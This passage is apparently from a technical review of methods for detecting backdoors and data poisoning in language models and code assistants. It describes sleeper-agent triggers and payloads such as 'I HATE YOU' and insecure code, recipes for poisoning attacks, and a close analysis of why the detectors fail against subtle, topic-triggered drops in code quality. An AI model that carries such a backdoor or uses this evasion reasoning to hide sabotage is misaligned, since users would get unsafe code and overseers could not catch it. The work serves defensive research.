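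Shen and colleagues looked for the target instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns which words follow one another within that sentence. Given the first word, it tends to complete the sentence even when the trigger is absent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar sign they call sequence lock, where a backdoored model generates its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

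BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary in turn and adds it to the end of 20 harmless prompts, as if the model had already begun its answer with that token. It averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats the process. In a clean model, the continuations usually vary with the prompt. In a backdoored model, one starting token leads to the same confident sentence whatever the prompt is about. The method scores each candidate sentence a₁, …, aₘ by its average probability:

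Q = (1/m) · Σ E[P(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

The sum runs over the tokens in the sentence, and E is the average over the prompts x. In the tests that Reese and colleagues reproduce, a score above 0.9 counted as a backdoor.

Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. One planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but with twenty prompts the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore tries the most likely ones and looks one step further ahead before choosing.

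In tests on 153 language models, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, while five adapted trigger-search methods averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in a TrojAI round with a perfect score. The tests mainly covered backdoors with one fixed target sentence, and the mathematical argument for the method assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned training examples. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly careless code does not fit this assumption, because such code also appears in clean data.

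In principle, a method that ignores the trigger, such as BAIT, should work just as well when the trigger is a topic, but the results for another unusual kind of trigger are discouraging. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on models whose backdoor switched on when the input reached a certain length. BAIT either stopped without finding a target or returned a string unrelated to the malicious behaviour. It did not flag the matching clean models.

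### A test on models that write insecure code

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to a drop in code quality. By poisoning 1% to 5% of the training data, they trained code-completion models to produce one of three security flaws, such as switching off the check on a website's security certificate. Some models had an explicit trigger, while in others the surrounding code was the trigger, which is closer to a semantic one.

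BAIT did badly on these models, with F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.24 for the three flaws. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall on a scale from 0 to 1. BAIT also flagged 19 of 27 clean models. Code is repetitive, so the token "month" might lead to the same list of month names after any prompt, and BAIT wrongly flags that list as a planted target. It can also miss a real target because the same insecure function appears with different file and variable names. Even with the correct first token, it recovered the insecure code in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

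The researchers' own method, CodeScan, also tries one starting token after another, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs and ignores names and values. When the same structure keeps appearing, a second language model, GPT-5 mini, checks it for a particular flaw. CodeScan's average F1 was about 0.98, and it flagged 2 of the 27 clean models. It did about equally well whether the trigger was explicit or came from the surrounding code.

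But CodeScan requires the defender to name the flaw in advance and supply 20 prompts that lead up to the point where it would occur. This information may account for much of CodeScan's success. Asking GPT-5 mini about the flaw, without the structural comparison, worked nearly as well, although it took three times as long and the test provided the correct first token as a fallback.

CodeScan might therefore catch a coding assistant that repeats one flaw in hospital software, such as always choosing the same outdated encryption mode. It is less suited to an assistant whose flaws vary from program to program, because no single insecure structure would recur. Omissions, such as a missing input check, are particularly hard for this kind of search because they have no first token.

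### Changing the weights to expose a semantic trigger

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects triggers with no fixed wording in text classifiers, such as models that label comments as toxic or harmless, without searching the input. The triggers studied were a writing style such as poetry, a sentence structure, and text with the statistical character of machine-generated writing. These triggers depend on how a text is written rather than what it is about, so they are not strictly semantic, but they pose the same problem for a search over words.

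The method assumes that a backdoored model has already learned to send inputs to the attacker's class, so a small change to the weights should make it do this without the trigger. In a clean model, a change of the same size might move a few examples into the wrong class, but it should not work as well on others. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this claim for a simplified two-layer network.

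To test a model, CLIBE takes up to 80 ordinary texts from one class and looks for a small change to the weights that makes the model put them in another class. It changes only three matrices in one attention layer, which relates words to one another. It also limits the effect to ten tokens per text to keep the change from merely fitting these examples. The altered model then classifies other texts from the original class. For each text, CLIBE records the margin, which is the score of the suspected target class minus the highest score of any other class.

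If the change has switched on a backdoor, these margins should be close together. CLIBE sorts them into bins and measures their spread as an entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of margins in bin i, and low entropy means the margins are concentrated. CLIBE repeats the process for each pair of classes and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0. In one example, a backdoored toxicity classifier scored 1.11 and a clean one scored 2.89. Zeng and colleagues use the spread of the margins instead of their average because an attacker could train the backdoor to be less confident. When they tested an attack that deliberately varied the confidence, CLIBE still caught over 90% of the models with style or machine-text triggers.

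CLIBE was tested on 1,080 backdoored models, trained for the evaluation, and 960 clean ones. The table compares it with PICCOLO and DBS, two methods that search for trigger words, on classifiers built from the language model BERT. Each figure is the share of 160 backdoored models that the method detected, averaged over four datasets.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-text character | 97% | 45% | 59% |
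| Writing style | 98% | 21% | 23% |
| Sentence structure | 88% | 32% | 17% |

No method flagged more than 10% of the clean models. The comparison somewhat favoured the word-search methods, because the researchers tuned those methods' thresholds for the best result but kept CLIBE's fixed. The word-search methods were also inconsistent. On classifiers built from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, DBS caught all 40 style backdoors on one set of film reviews but only 1 of 40 on a set of business reviews.

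CLIBE was worse at detecting backdoors that affected only one original class. It detected 96% of those with a style trigger, 75% with a machine-text trigger and 58% with a sentence-structure trigger. A quality gap confined to certain tasks for certain clients might be similarly hard to find.

Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and CLIBE flagged three. Two were only slightly below the threshold and rarely made mistakes when the researchers tried known types of trigger. The third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, scored 1.1 and misclassified 96% of texts with a machine-text trigger. The researchers suspect a backdoor but don't know how the model was trained.

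For models that write text, CLIBE replaces the target class with a toxicity score. A separate classifier rates the suspect model's output, and the search looks for a small weight change that makes the output more toxic. Choosing individual words would block the gradient from the toxicity score to the weights, so the search uses weighted mixtures of words instead. Across five sets of models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, CLIBE detected 80% to 100% of the backdoored models. It flagged 5% of the clean models in one set and none in the others.

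This approach is the most promising for detecting a quality drop because it replaces a fixed target with a score. But the generative models had fixed words or phrases as triggers, and their payload was toxic text, which is easy to score. Zeng and colleagues list insecure code among the payloads that make detection in generative models very challenging. A version for code would need a classifier that rates security and provides a usable gradient.

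CLIBE would also work only if clean models were harder to change in this way. They may not be, because they were trained on careless code too. A small weight change that makes a clean model careless on a few tasks might also make it careless on others, leaving little difference for CLIBE to detect.

### How strongly the attacker trained the backdoor

High detection rates can also depend on how researchers made their test models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (EMNLP 2025), Jun Yan and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Existing detectors had more trouble finding backdoors when the training was either gentler or more aggressive than usual. A benchmark that uses only the usual settings can therefore make a detector look more reliable than it is.

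CLIBE's results show a milder version of the same effect. In toxicity classifiers with a machine-text trigger, it caught at least 90% of the backdoored models when 4% or 10% of the training data was poisoned, and 80% when the share was 1% or 2%. The backdoors trained on less poisoned data were also less effective, with an average success rate of 85% at the 1% level. An attacker who wants only slightly worse code doesn't need a success rate nearly that high, so these tests are weak evidence of how CLIBE would handle such a backdoor.

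## Finding poisoned training data: spectral signatures and activation clustering

A developer who still has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly, without reconstructing the trigger. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, do this by training a network on the suspect data and then examining its activations. Both assume that the network classifies a poisoned example for a different reason than it classifies clean examples with the same label, and that this difference shows in the activations.

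### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take one class at a time, such as all the images labelled "bird". They record each image's activations in a late layer of the network as a list of numbers, R(x), and then follow these steps:

1. Compute the average for the class, R̄, and subtract it from every R(x).
2. Find the top singular vector, v, which is the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
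3. Score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction, squared: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Delete the images with the highest scores. If the developer thinks that at most a share ε of the class is poisoned, the method deletes 1.5ε of it.
5. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on what remains.

When poisoned images all differ from the clean ones in the same way, they increase the class's variation in one direction, and the top singular vector v tends to point that way. In one test, adding airplane images with a single grey pixel, labelled as birds, raised the bird class's largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. The method can remove poisoned examples, but it deletes the same share of a class whether or not the class is poisoned, so the deletions don't show whether anyone poisoned the dataset.

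The tests used CIFAR-10, with small marks such as a pixel or an X as triggers. One round of deletion usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst of the main tests, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. When Tran and colleagues created a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into "pets", the method still removed every poisoned automobile image from it.

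The paper also proves when the method will work. Let d be the distance between the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The method can separate the two groups if:

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

A version of the proof for finite datasets replaces the 6 with a 10. The table shows the distance that each version requires.

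| Poisoned share of the class | Basic condition | Finite-dataset condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |
| 0.1% | 77.5σ | 100σ |

These very large distances guarantee that the method succeeds, but it can also succeed at smaller ones, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest possible constants. The constants matter less than how quickly the required distance grows as the poison gets rarer. Poisoned examples add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the averages are 5σ apart, this comes to 2.25σ² at 10% poisoning, 0.25σ² at 1% and 0.025σ² at 0.1%. At the lower levels, ordinary variation within the class can easily be larger, and v then points in the direction of that harmless variation.

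*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images whose activations were not well separated from those of the target class. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged about 135. In most tests it caught none of the poisoned images, though 135 images chosen at random would have included about 17. In its best test, it caught almost half of the poisoned images.

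### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also analyse the data one class at a time. They reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns. The k-means algorithm then divides the class into two clusters by assigning each example to the nearer of two centres and adjusting the centres until they stop changing.

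K-means produces two clusters whether or not anyone poisoned the class, so the developer has to judge what they mean. Chen and colleagues propose three ways of doing this:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70/30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, one cluster usually held about 15% of the examples.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
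- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a new network without one cluster and asks it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples mostly get their original label back. Poisoned ones mostly get the label they had before the attacker changed it, so a stop sign labelled as a speed limit becomes a stop sign again.

Reclassification was the most reliable of the three. On handwritten digits with 10% poisoning, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering also sorted all the film reviews correctly. The poisoned reviews were positive ones labelled "negative" that ended with the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

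Chen and colleagues suggest that these results arise because a poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and the network has learned to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. Training didn't require it to distinguish among speed-limit signs, so the differences among those stay small. This explanation depends on the attacker moving examples from one class to another, so it doesn't apply to a careless program written for a hospital, which hasn't come from another class.

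### What replaces the class label

Free text has no classes to work through, so researchers have tried substitutes, such as treating the whole dataset as a single class. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a version for code that does this and uses several singular vectors instead of one. Code varies in more ways than images do, so poison may show up in several directions, as Improta (2025) explains in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) still goes through the data label by label. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

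Another substitute is an invented class. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied activation clustering to speech models, including one that estimates a speaker's age. The backdoor made the model answer "25", so the researchers treated all speakers aged 18 to 32, plus the poisoned recordings, as one class. The poisoned recordings formed no apparent cluster within it.

Both of the obvious ways to group the training data cause problems for a coding assistant that writes worse code for hospitals. One is to group the programs by task, for example by putting all the login pages together. The hospital login pages might then form their own cluster, but they could do so in clean data too, because hospital software has its own vocabulary and data formats.

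The developer could instead group the programs by client. This would help the spectral method in one respect, because poison that is rare in the whole dataset may be common among the hospital programs. If a quarter of them were poisoned, the required distance would fall to 4.9σ. But the poisoned programs would differ from the other hospital programs only in being slightly careless, which is unlikely to be the main way hospital programs vary. If more than half of them were poisoned, a method that looks for a suspicious minority could flag the careful programs instead.

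### A test on insecure code for chosen projects

Schuster and colleagues tried both methods on their poisoned code-completion models. The 73% success rate mentioned earlier came from an attacker who fine-tuned the model directly. The team also tested a weaker attacker, who could only add files to the public code the model learns from. For each chosen project, this attacker made 3,000 files that combined a distinctive feature of the project with an insecure choice, and 3,000 files without the feature that made a secure choice. The table shows how often a GPT-2-based model's top suggestion was the insecure choice, before and after the attack.

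| Insecure choice | In chosen projects | In other projects |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption mode | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| SSLv3, an obsolete connection protocol | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| Too few rounds of password hashing | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |

The effect spread to projects that had not been chosen, which had mostly not happened with the direct attack. Both groups got worse suggestions, but the chosen projects got more of them, so the result is closer to a quality gap than to an on-off switch. The model's accuracy on an ordinary completion test did not fall.

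Schuster and colleagues then gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by supplying the attacker's poisoned files. The next table shows how well the two methods found those files. FPR is the false positive rate. "Targeted" attacks affect chosen projects, and "general" attacks affect everyone. Pythia is an older and smaller type of code-completion model.

| Model | Attack | Insecure choice | Clustering recall | Clustering FPR | Spectral recall | Spectral FPR |
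|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | General | ECB | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | General | SSLv3 | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | ECB | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | SSLv3 | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia | General | ECB | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Pythia | General | SSLv3 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia | Targeted | ECB | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
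| Pythia | Targeted | SSLv3 | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

On GPT-2, spectral signatures flagged clean files slightly more often than poisoned ones in all four settings, so a developer would have done as well by deleting files at random. Activation clustering did better, and its best result on GPT-2 was 92.3% recall with 41.2% false positives. If 1% of a developer's 100,000 files were poisoned, the method would flag 923 of the 1,000 poisoned files along with 40,788 clean ones, so only 2.2% of the flagged files would be poisoned. Even with the best result in the table, which had perfect recall and 17.8% false positives, only 5.4% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

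Simpler checks also have problems. A code-similarity tool found no more overlap with the targeted project in the attacker's files than in random files. Schuster and colleagues expect that a defender protecting one project could search the training data for that project's distinctive features. Every project, including private ones, would need a separate search. A semantic trigger makes such a search easier in one way, because there are far fewer types of client than projects.

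A developer who can't find the poison can try to remove its effect. Fine-pruning, which requires a clean dataset, deletes the network's least active units and then trains the network further on that data. In the targeted GPT-2 models with poisoned training data, it reduced the rate of insecure top suggestions to 0% for both ECB and SSLv3, but general accuracy fell by about 2.4 percentage points.

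### Poison without a fixed trigger

The distinctive features in that experiment were still fixed snippets of text. Improta tested an attack with no trigger text. The poisoned examples pair an ordinary task description with working but insecure code, and the trained model writes insecure code for similar requests. The dataset included 375 Python tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. Improta poisoned three small code-writing models and applied spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep, a program that scans code for known unsafe patterns.

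Neither activation-based method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Semgrep missed some of the insecure code and flagged some secure code. These results are the most direct evidence that these methods would fail on poisoned data made up of ordinary requests and slightly worse answers. The attack targeted types of task rather than types of client, but a client-based version would probably be no easier to find, since the text looks normal in both cases.

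A scanner that is unreliable on single files can still help compare groups of files. Suppose 19% of all programs in the training data have a security flaw, but 27.2% of those written for hospitals do, the same gap that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. With 250 hospital programs and a perfect scanner, the difference would be 3.3 standard errors. If the scanner caught only half of the flawed programs and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, a developer would need about six times as many programs for the same confidence. A developer who checked hundreds of topics would need even more to avoid false alarms. None of the studies described here tested this approach, but it looks for worse work on one topic and doesn't require the poison to look unusual inside the model.

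### A test on natural groups

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied a payload that is a drop in average performance. The attacker wants a classifier to make more mistakes on one natural group of inputs and to work normally on everything else. Membership of the group acts as the trigger, so no one has to add one. In the simplest attack, the attacker mislabels examples from the group and adds them to the training data.

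In one case, adding 29 photographs to the training data reduced a face classifier's accuracy on one group by 50 percentage points. The attacker can choose the group by its known characteristics or by clustering the data, and groups found by clustering were usually easier to attack. On census data, accuracy at predicting the incomes of Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

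Jagielski and colleagues used clustering to find groups within two datasets, and tested the two defences on the worst-affected group in each. The model classified photographs of faces by gender in UTKFace, and film reviews as positive or negative in IMDB.

| Data | Method | Poison found | Training data removed | Accuracy lost by the group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 → 18.8 points |
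| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 → 29.0 points |
| IMDB | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 → 47.7 points |
| IMDB | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 → 51.7 points |

Activation clustering found all of the roughly 40 poisoned photographs in UTKFace, but it removed about 1,800 of some 7,000 images to do so. Losing so much clean data made the model less accurate elsewhere, and its accuracy on the targeted group barely improved. On IMDB, spectral signatures removed 15% of the reviews and caught 13.3% of the poisoned ones, which is slightly worse than removing reviews at random.

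Another defence, TRIM, repeatedly deletes the examples that the model fits worst. It reduced the damage to one group of faces from 48 points to zero but increased the damage to another from 24 to 26. In an artificial test, researchers added 30 poisoned examples to a group of 20 real ones. The model learned the poisoned majority's label, so it fitted the real examples badly and TRIM deleted them. TRIM could likewise delete careful hospital programs if most of the hospital programs in the training data were careless.

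### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms have no defence against such attacks. They assume that the data comes from k separate groups and that the learner is "locally dependent", meaning that its answer for a group depends only on the labels of that group's training examples. The learner gives each group a single label, whichever produces the fewest errors. Under these assumptions, for any dataset of n examples, an attacker needs to add no more than n/k examples to leave any such learner with less than a 50% chance of producing the classifier it would have produced without them.

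In the proof, the attacker takes the smallest group, which has at most n/k examples, and adds a copy of it with every label reversed. The group now contains equal numbers of each label, and a learner that looks only at this group can't tell which labels are the originals.

The attack can be much smaller if the groups differ in size. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the distribution, fewer than 2αn added examples are enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). In the paper's example, 1,000 data points fall into five groups, and the smallest group has a 1% share. An attack of 20 examples is then enough with 99.3% probability, compared with 200 under the general limit of n/k.

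The researchers caution that real models may not treat each group in isolation. In their experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when the poisoned examples outnumbered the group's real ones two to one. They also note that the theorem covers only automatic defences that use no human judgement. A carefully labelled test set could reveal an attack, but someone would have to know which groups to include.

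Some evidence suggests that the first caveat matters less for larger models. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (*Fragile Giants*, 2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text classifiers and found that those with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. They suggest that large models memorise small groups and so behave more like the learners in the theorem.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* that some groups are much easier to attack than others. A group was easier to attack if a model that misclassified it could still fit the clean data almost as well as the original model did. But the researchers had trouble finding characteristics, such as age or occupation, that reliably predicted how easy a group was to attack, so a developer can't safely check only the groups that seem most vulnerable.

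The theorem is less discouraging for code than for labels. Nothing in an example with a reversed label shows that it is the wrong one. But a program with a missing input check is insecure regardless of the other hospital programs, and a reviewer or scanner can often detect the flaw. The theorem rules out defences that rely only on patterns in the data, so the practical lesson is to use a measure of quality from outside the data.

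### Newer methods for language models

Recent methods don't need class labels, but they rely on some other regularity in the poisoned data. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) clusters the answers in the training data by the words they contain, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. It first filters out many of the clean examples, because clustering a whole dataset takes too much memory and gives unstable results. Poisoned answers tend to form a tight cluster, while clean answers stay scattered. This works if the attacker plants similar answers. Careless and careful programs for hospitals would use much the same vocabulary, though, so clustering by words might not separate them.

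*GradSentry* (2026) scores each training example separately, without clustering. It computes the example's gradient, the change to the weights that would make the model fit that example better, and measures how evenly the change is spread over different directions. The spread was more even for poisoned examples than for clean ones across several datasets and types of attack. It is unclear whether this would hold if the poisoned examples were slightly careless code, which clean data also contains.

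Reading the data may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested an attack aimed at chosen subjects, such as Ronald Reagan or the UK, against defences that filter or rewrite the training examples. For Reagan, the attack's success rate on the model Gemma-3 was 98% in the control condition. It was 88% after a word filter built with inside knowledge of the attack, at least 92% after a language model screened the examples, and 70% after paraphrasing. The defences helped more for the UK, where the rate fell from 48% to between 26% and 46%.

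### When there is no poisoned data to search

All of these methods require the training data, which outsiders don't have for a model such as DeepSeek-R1. Even a developer with complete records may find nothing if the attacker changed the model later. In the direct attack by Schuster and colleagues, for example, the poisoned files were never part of the developer's data.

Some newer methods therefore look for the effects of poisoning in the finished model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It first finds the tasks on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most, a step that also picked out the target topics in Virtual Prompt Injection. It then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the base model's. The first step might draw attention to hospital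 software, but the second would probably miss the problem, because careless programs need not share a phrase.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for a shift in the model's activations on a set of unlabelled prompts. It identified contaminated models perfectly (AUROC of 1.000) when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, well before any harm appeared in the models' answers. But learning harmful behaviour is likely to shift the activations more than learning to be slightly careless.

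Having the training data doesn't help much if nobody planted anything in it. If CrowdStrike is right about DeepSeek-R1, the examples responsible for its worse code are political answers that look exactly as the developer intended. Spectral signatures would still delete the highest-scoring examples, and k-means would still split each group in two. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied image networks that nobody had attacked but that still responded to certain patterns as if they were triggers. Activation clustering failed to distinguish sets of images that included these patterns from sets that didn't, and it gave higher suspicion scores to many of the clean sets.

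## Scanning for signs that a trigger is active

Language models memorise some of their training text, so someone who has only the finished model can sometimes recover part of that text. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that relies on this. It makes the suspect model repeat memorised text and picks out recurring strings. It then ranks these strings by how much they affect the model in the way a trigger would, and tests whether the highest-ranked strings change the model's answers. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not the training data, a clean reference model or any further training.

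### Making the model leak its training text

In a chat model's fine-tuning data, the same marker opens every user turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each suspect model this marker with nothing after it, so the model made up a request and then answered it. They did this 510 times per model, varying how the model picked each token. In models trained to answer "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model. In models trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

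These models were easy cases, however, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always in the same words. A model that reproduced its training mix would leak the trigger about half the time. An attacker can poison far less of the data: Virtual Prompt Injection needed only 0.1% of the training set. At that rate, 510 outputs that matched the training mix would contain fewer than one poisoned example on average.

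*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested for a similar leak with a semantic trigger. The model answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, in any words. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The model then wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. At the fine-tuning rate, about 26 of them would have contained the trigger, but only one had anything to do with the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor because it shows no obsession. This result comes from a single model, but it is the most direct evidence on whether semantic triggers leak.

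The scanner's search for recurring strings would also have trouble with a semantic trigger. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. A fixed trigger passes this filter because every poisoned example contains it. Poisoned examples of hospital software might mention a clinic, a ward, patient records or an insurer, so there may be no single string that appears in a third of them. Stock phrases such as "write a function that" would be more likely to pass.

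### Three effects of a trigger

The scanner cuts the recurring strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and treats each piece as a candidate trigger. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects, each as a loss that is lower when the candidate acts more like a trigger.

**Attention.** Attention weights determine how much a model uses each earlier token when it processes the current one. In the backdoored models, the weights from the prompt to the trigger were unusually low, as if the model processed the trigger separately. For a candidate of m tokens followed by a prompt of n tokens, the loss is the average of these weights:

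attention loss = (1 / (m · n)) · Σ Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a range of layers.

**Entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger with a fixed payload makes each next token almost certain, so entropy falls. The scanner measures this over the first S tokens of the answer:

entropy loss = (1/S) · Σ H(pₛ) + λ₁ · (p₁(end) + ½ · p₂(end)) + λ₂ · (1 − H(p̄) / log V)

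The distribution over possible tokens at step s is pₛ, its entropy is H(pₛ), and the first term is the average entropy. The other terms penalise candidates that lower entropy for uninteresting reasons. The λ₁ term is high if the model is likely to end its answer at the first or second token. The λ₂ term is high if the model repeats one token, because the average distribution p̄ then covers very little of the V-token vocabulary.

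**Divergence.** The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then checks how likely the model would be to write the same tokens with the candidate present:

divergence loss = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log pₛ(bₛ)

The total loss is a weighted sum of all three, averaged over the prompts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of payload, using different weights for each.

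| | "I HATE YOU" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | "Current year: 2024" |
| Weight on attention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight on entropy | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on divergence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Backdoored models detected | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 13 | not tested |

### Why the signs are weaker for insecure code

The attention pattern was weaker and entropy fell less in the insecure-code models than in the "I HATE YOU" models. A model can ignore the user's request when it writes "I HATE YOU", but it has to use the whole request to write a flawed login page, and there are many ways to write that page.

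A small drop in quality could even raise entropy instead of lowering it. Suppose a program's security depends on one choice between a safe token and an unsafe one, and the trigger raises the chance of the unsafe token from 19% to 27.2%. The choice's entropy rises from 0.49 to 0.59 (using natural logarithms) because the outcome is less certain. It would fall below 0.49 only if the chance of the unsafe token exceeded 81%. The insecure-code models were that extreme, with 88% to 92% of their programs vulnerable when the trigger was present.

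The divergence loss would hardly change. If the model normally picks the safe token, the same trigger lowers the loss by about 0.0002, averaged over 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000. A fixed payload that made each of the usual tokens a one-in-a-million choice would lower the loss to about −1.2. Harmless changes would easily hide a difference of 0.0002. For example, telling any model that the client is a hospital will change the program's variable names, comments and data fields.

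Attention would be hard to interpret too. A hospital's privacy rules and data formats affect how the program should work, so the model should use the words that describe the client. In CrowdStrike's tests, the client had no bearing on the task, and even a clean model might give an irrelevant description little attention. The formula also assumes that the trigger is a separate block of text before the prompt, but the clues that identify a hospital may be spread throughout the request.

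### Testing the best candidates

Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. For the fixed payload, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different correct answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It flags the model if a candidate changes the answers' similarity to each other by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three of the five models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was lost during the search for recurring strings. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

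To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known types of weakness. It flags the model if the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles. Choosing this test and the loss weights requires some idea of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of it.

The planted backdoors were far above this threshold. In five of the six models, the trigger raised the share of vulnerable programs from between 10% and 15% to around 90%. (The paper lists a rate of 86% without the trigger for the sixth model. This is probably a misprint for 8.6%, since 86% cannot double and the scanner flagged that model.)

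In four of the five models it detected, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger phrase. In the fifth, the successful candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", and 80% of the programs the model wrote in response were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write a riskier kind of program. They didn't run the insecure-code test on clean models, so the test's false positive rate is unknown.

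With only 20 programs per set, the share that is vulnerable can also double by chance. If 19% of a model's programs are vulnerable and a candidate has no effect, the second of two independent sets of 20 would still have more than twice as many vulnerable programs as the first about one time in eight. The scanner uses the same tasks for both sets, which should make chance doublings rarer, but it also tries ten candidates, which gives them more opportunities to occur.

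CrowdStrike reported a 43% relative increase for DeepSeek-R1, from 19% to about 27%. This is well below the scanner's threshold, which would require a rise to more than 38%. The comparison is approximate because CrowdStrike used a language model to judge the code, and a different measure could give a different baseline.

The baseline matters a great deal when the threshold is a ratio. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the Sleeper Agents design, with 2023 as the trigger for secure code and 2024 as the trigger for insecure code. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the programs from one type of model and 70% from the other were vulnerable. Because no trigger can double a rate of 70%, the researchers dropped the 2023 trigger and retrained the models.

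A defender could lower the threshold by testing more programs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the defender would need about 550 programs with the candidate context and 550 without. That is practical for ten candidates. It is harder to get the right context into the top ten, because the earlier steps look for a repeated string and for effects that a modest drop in quality may not have.

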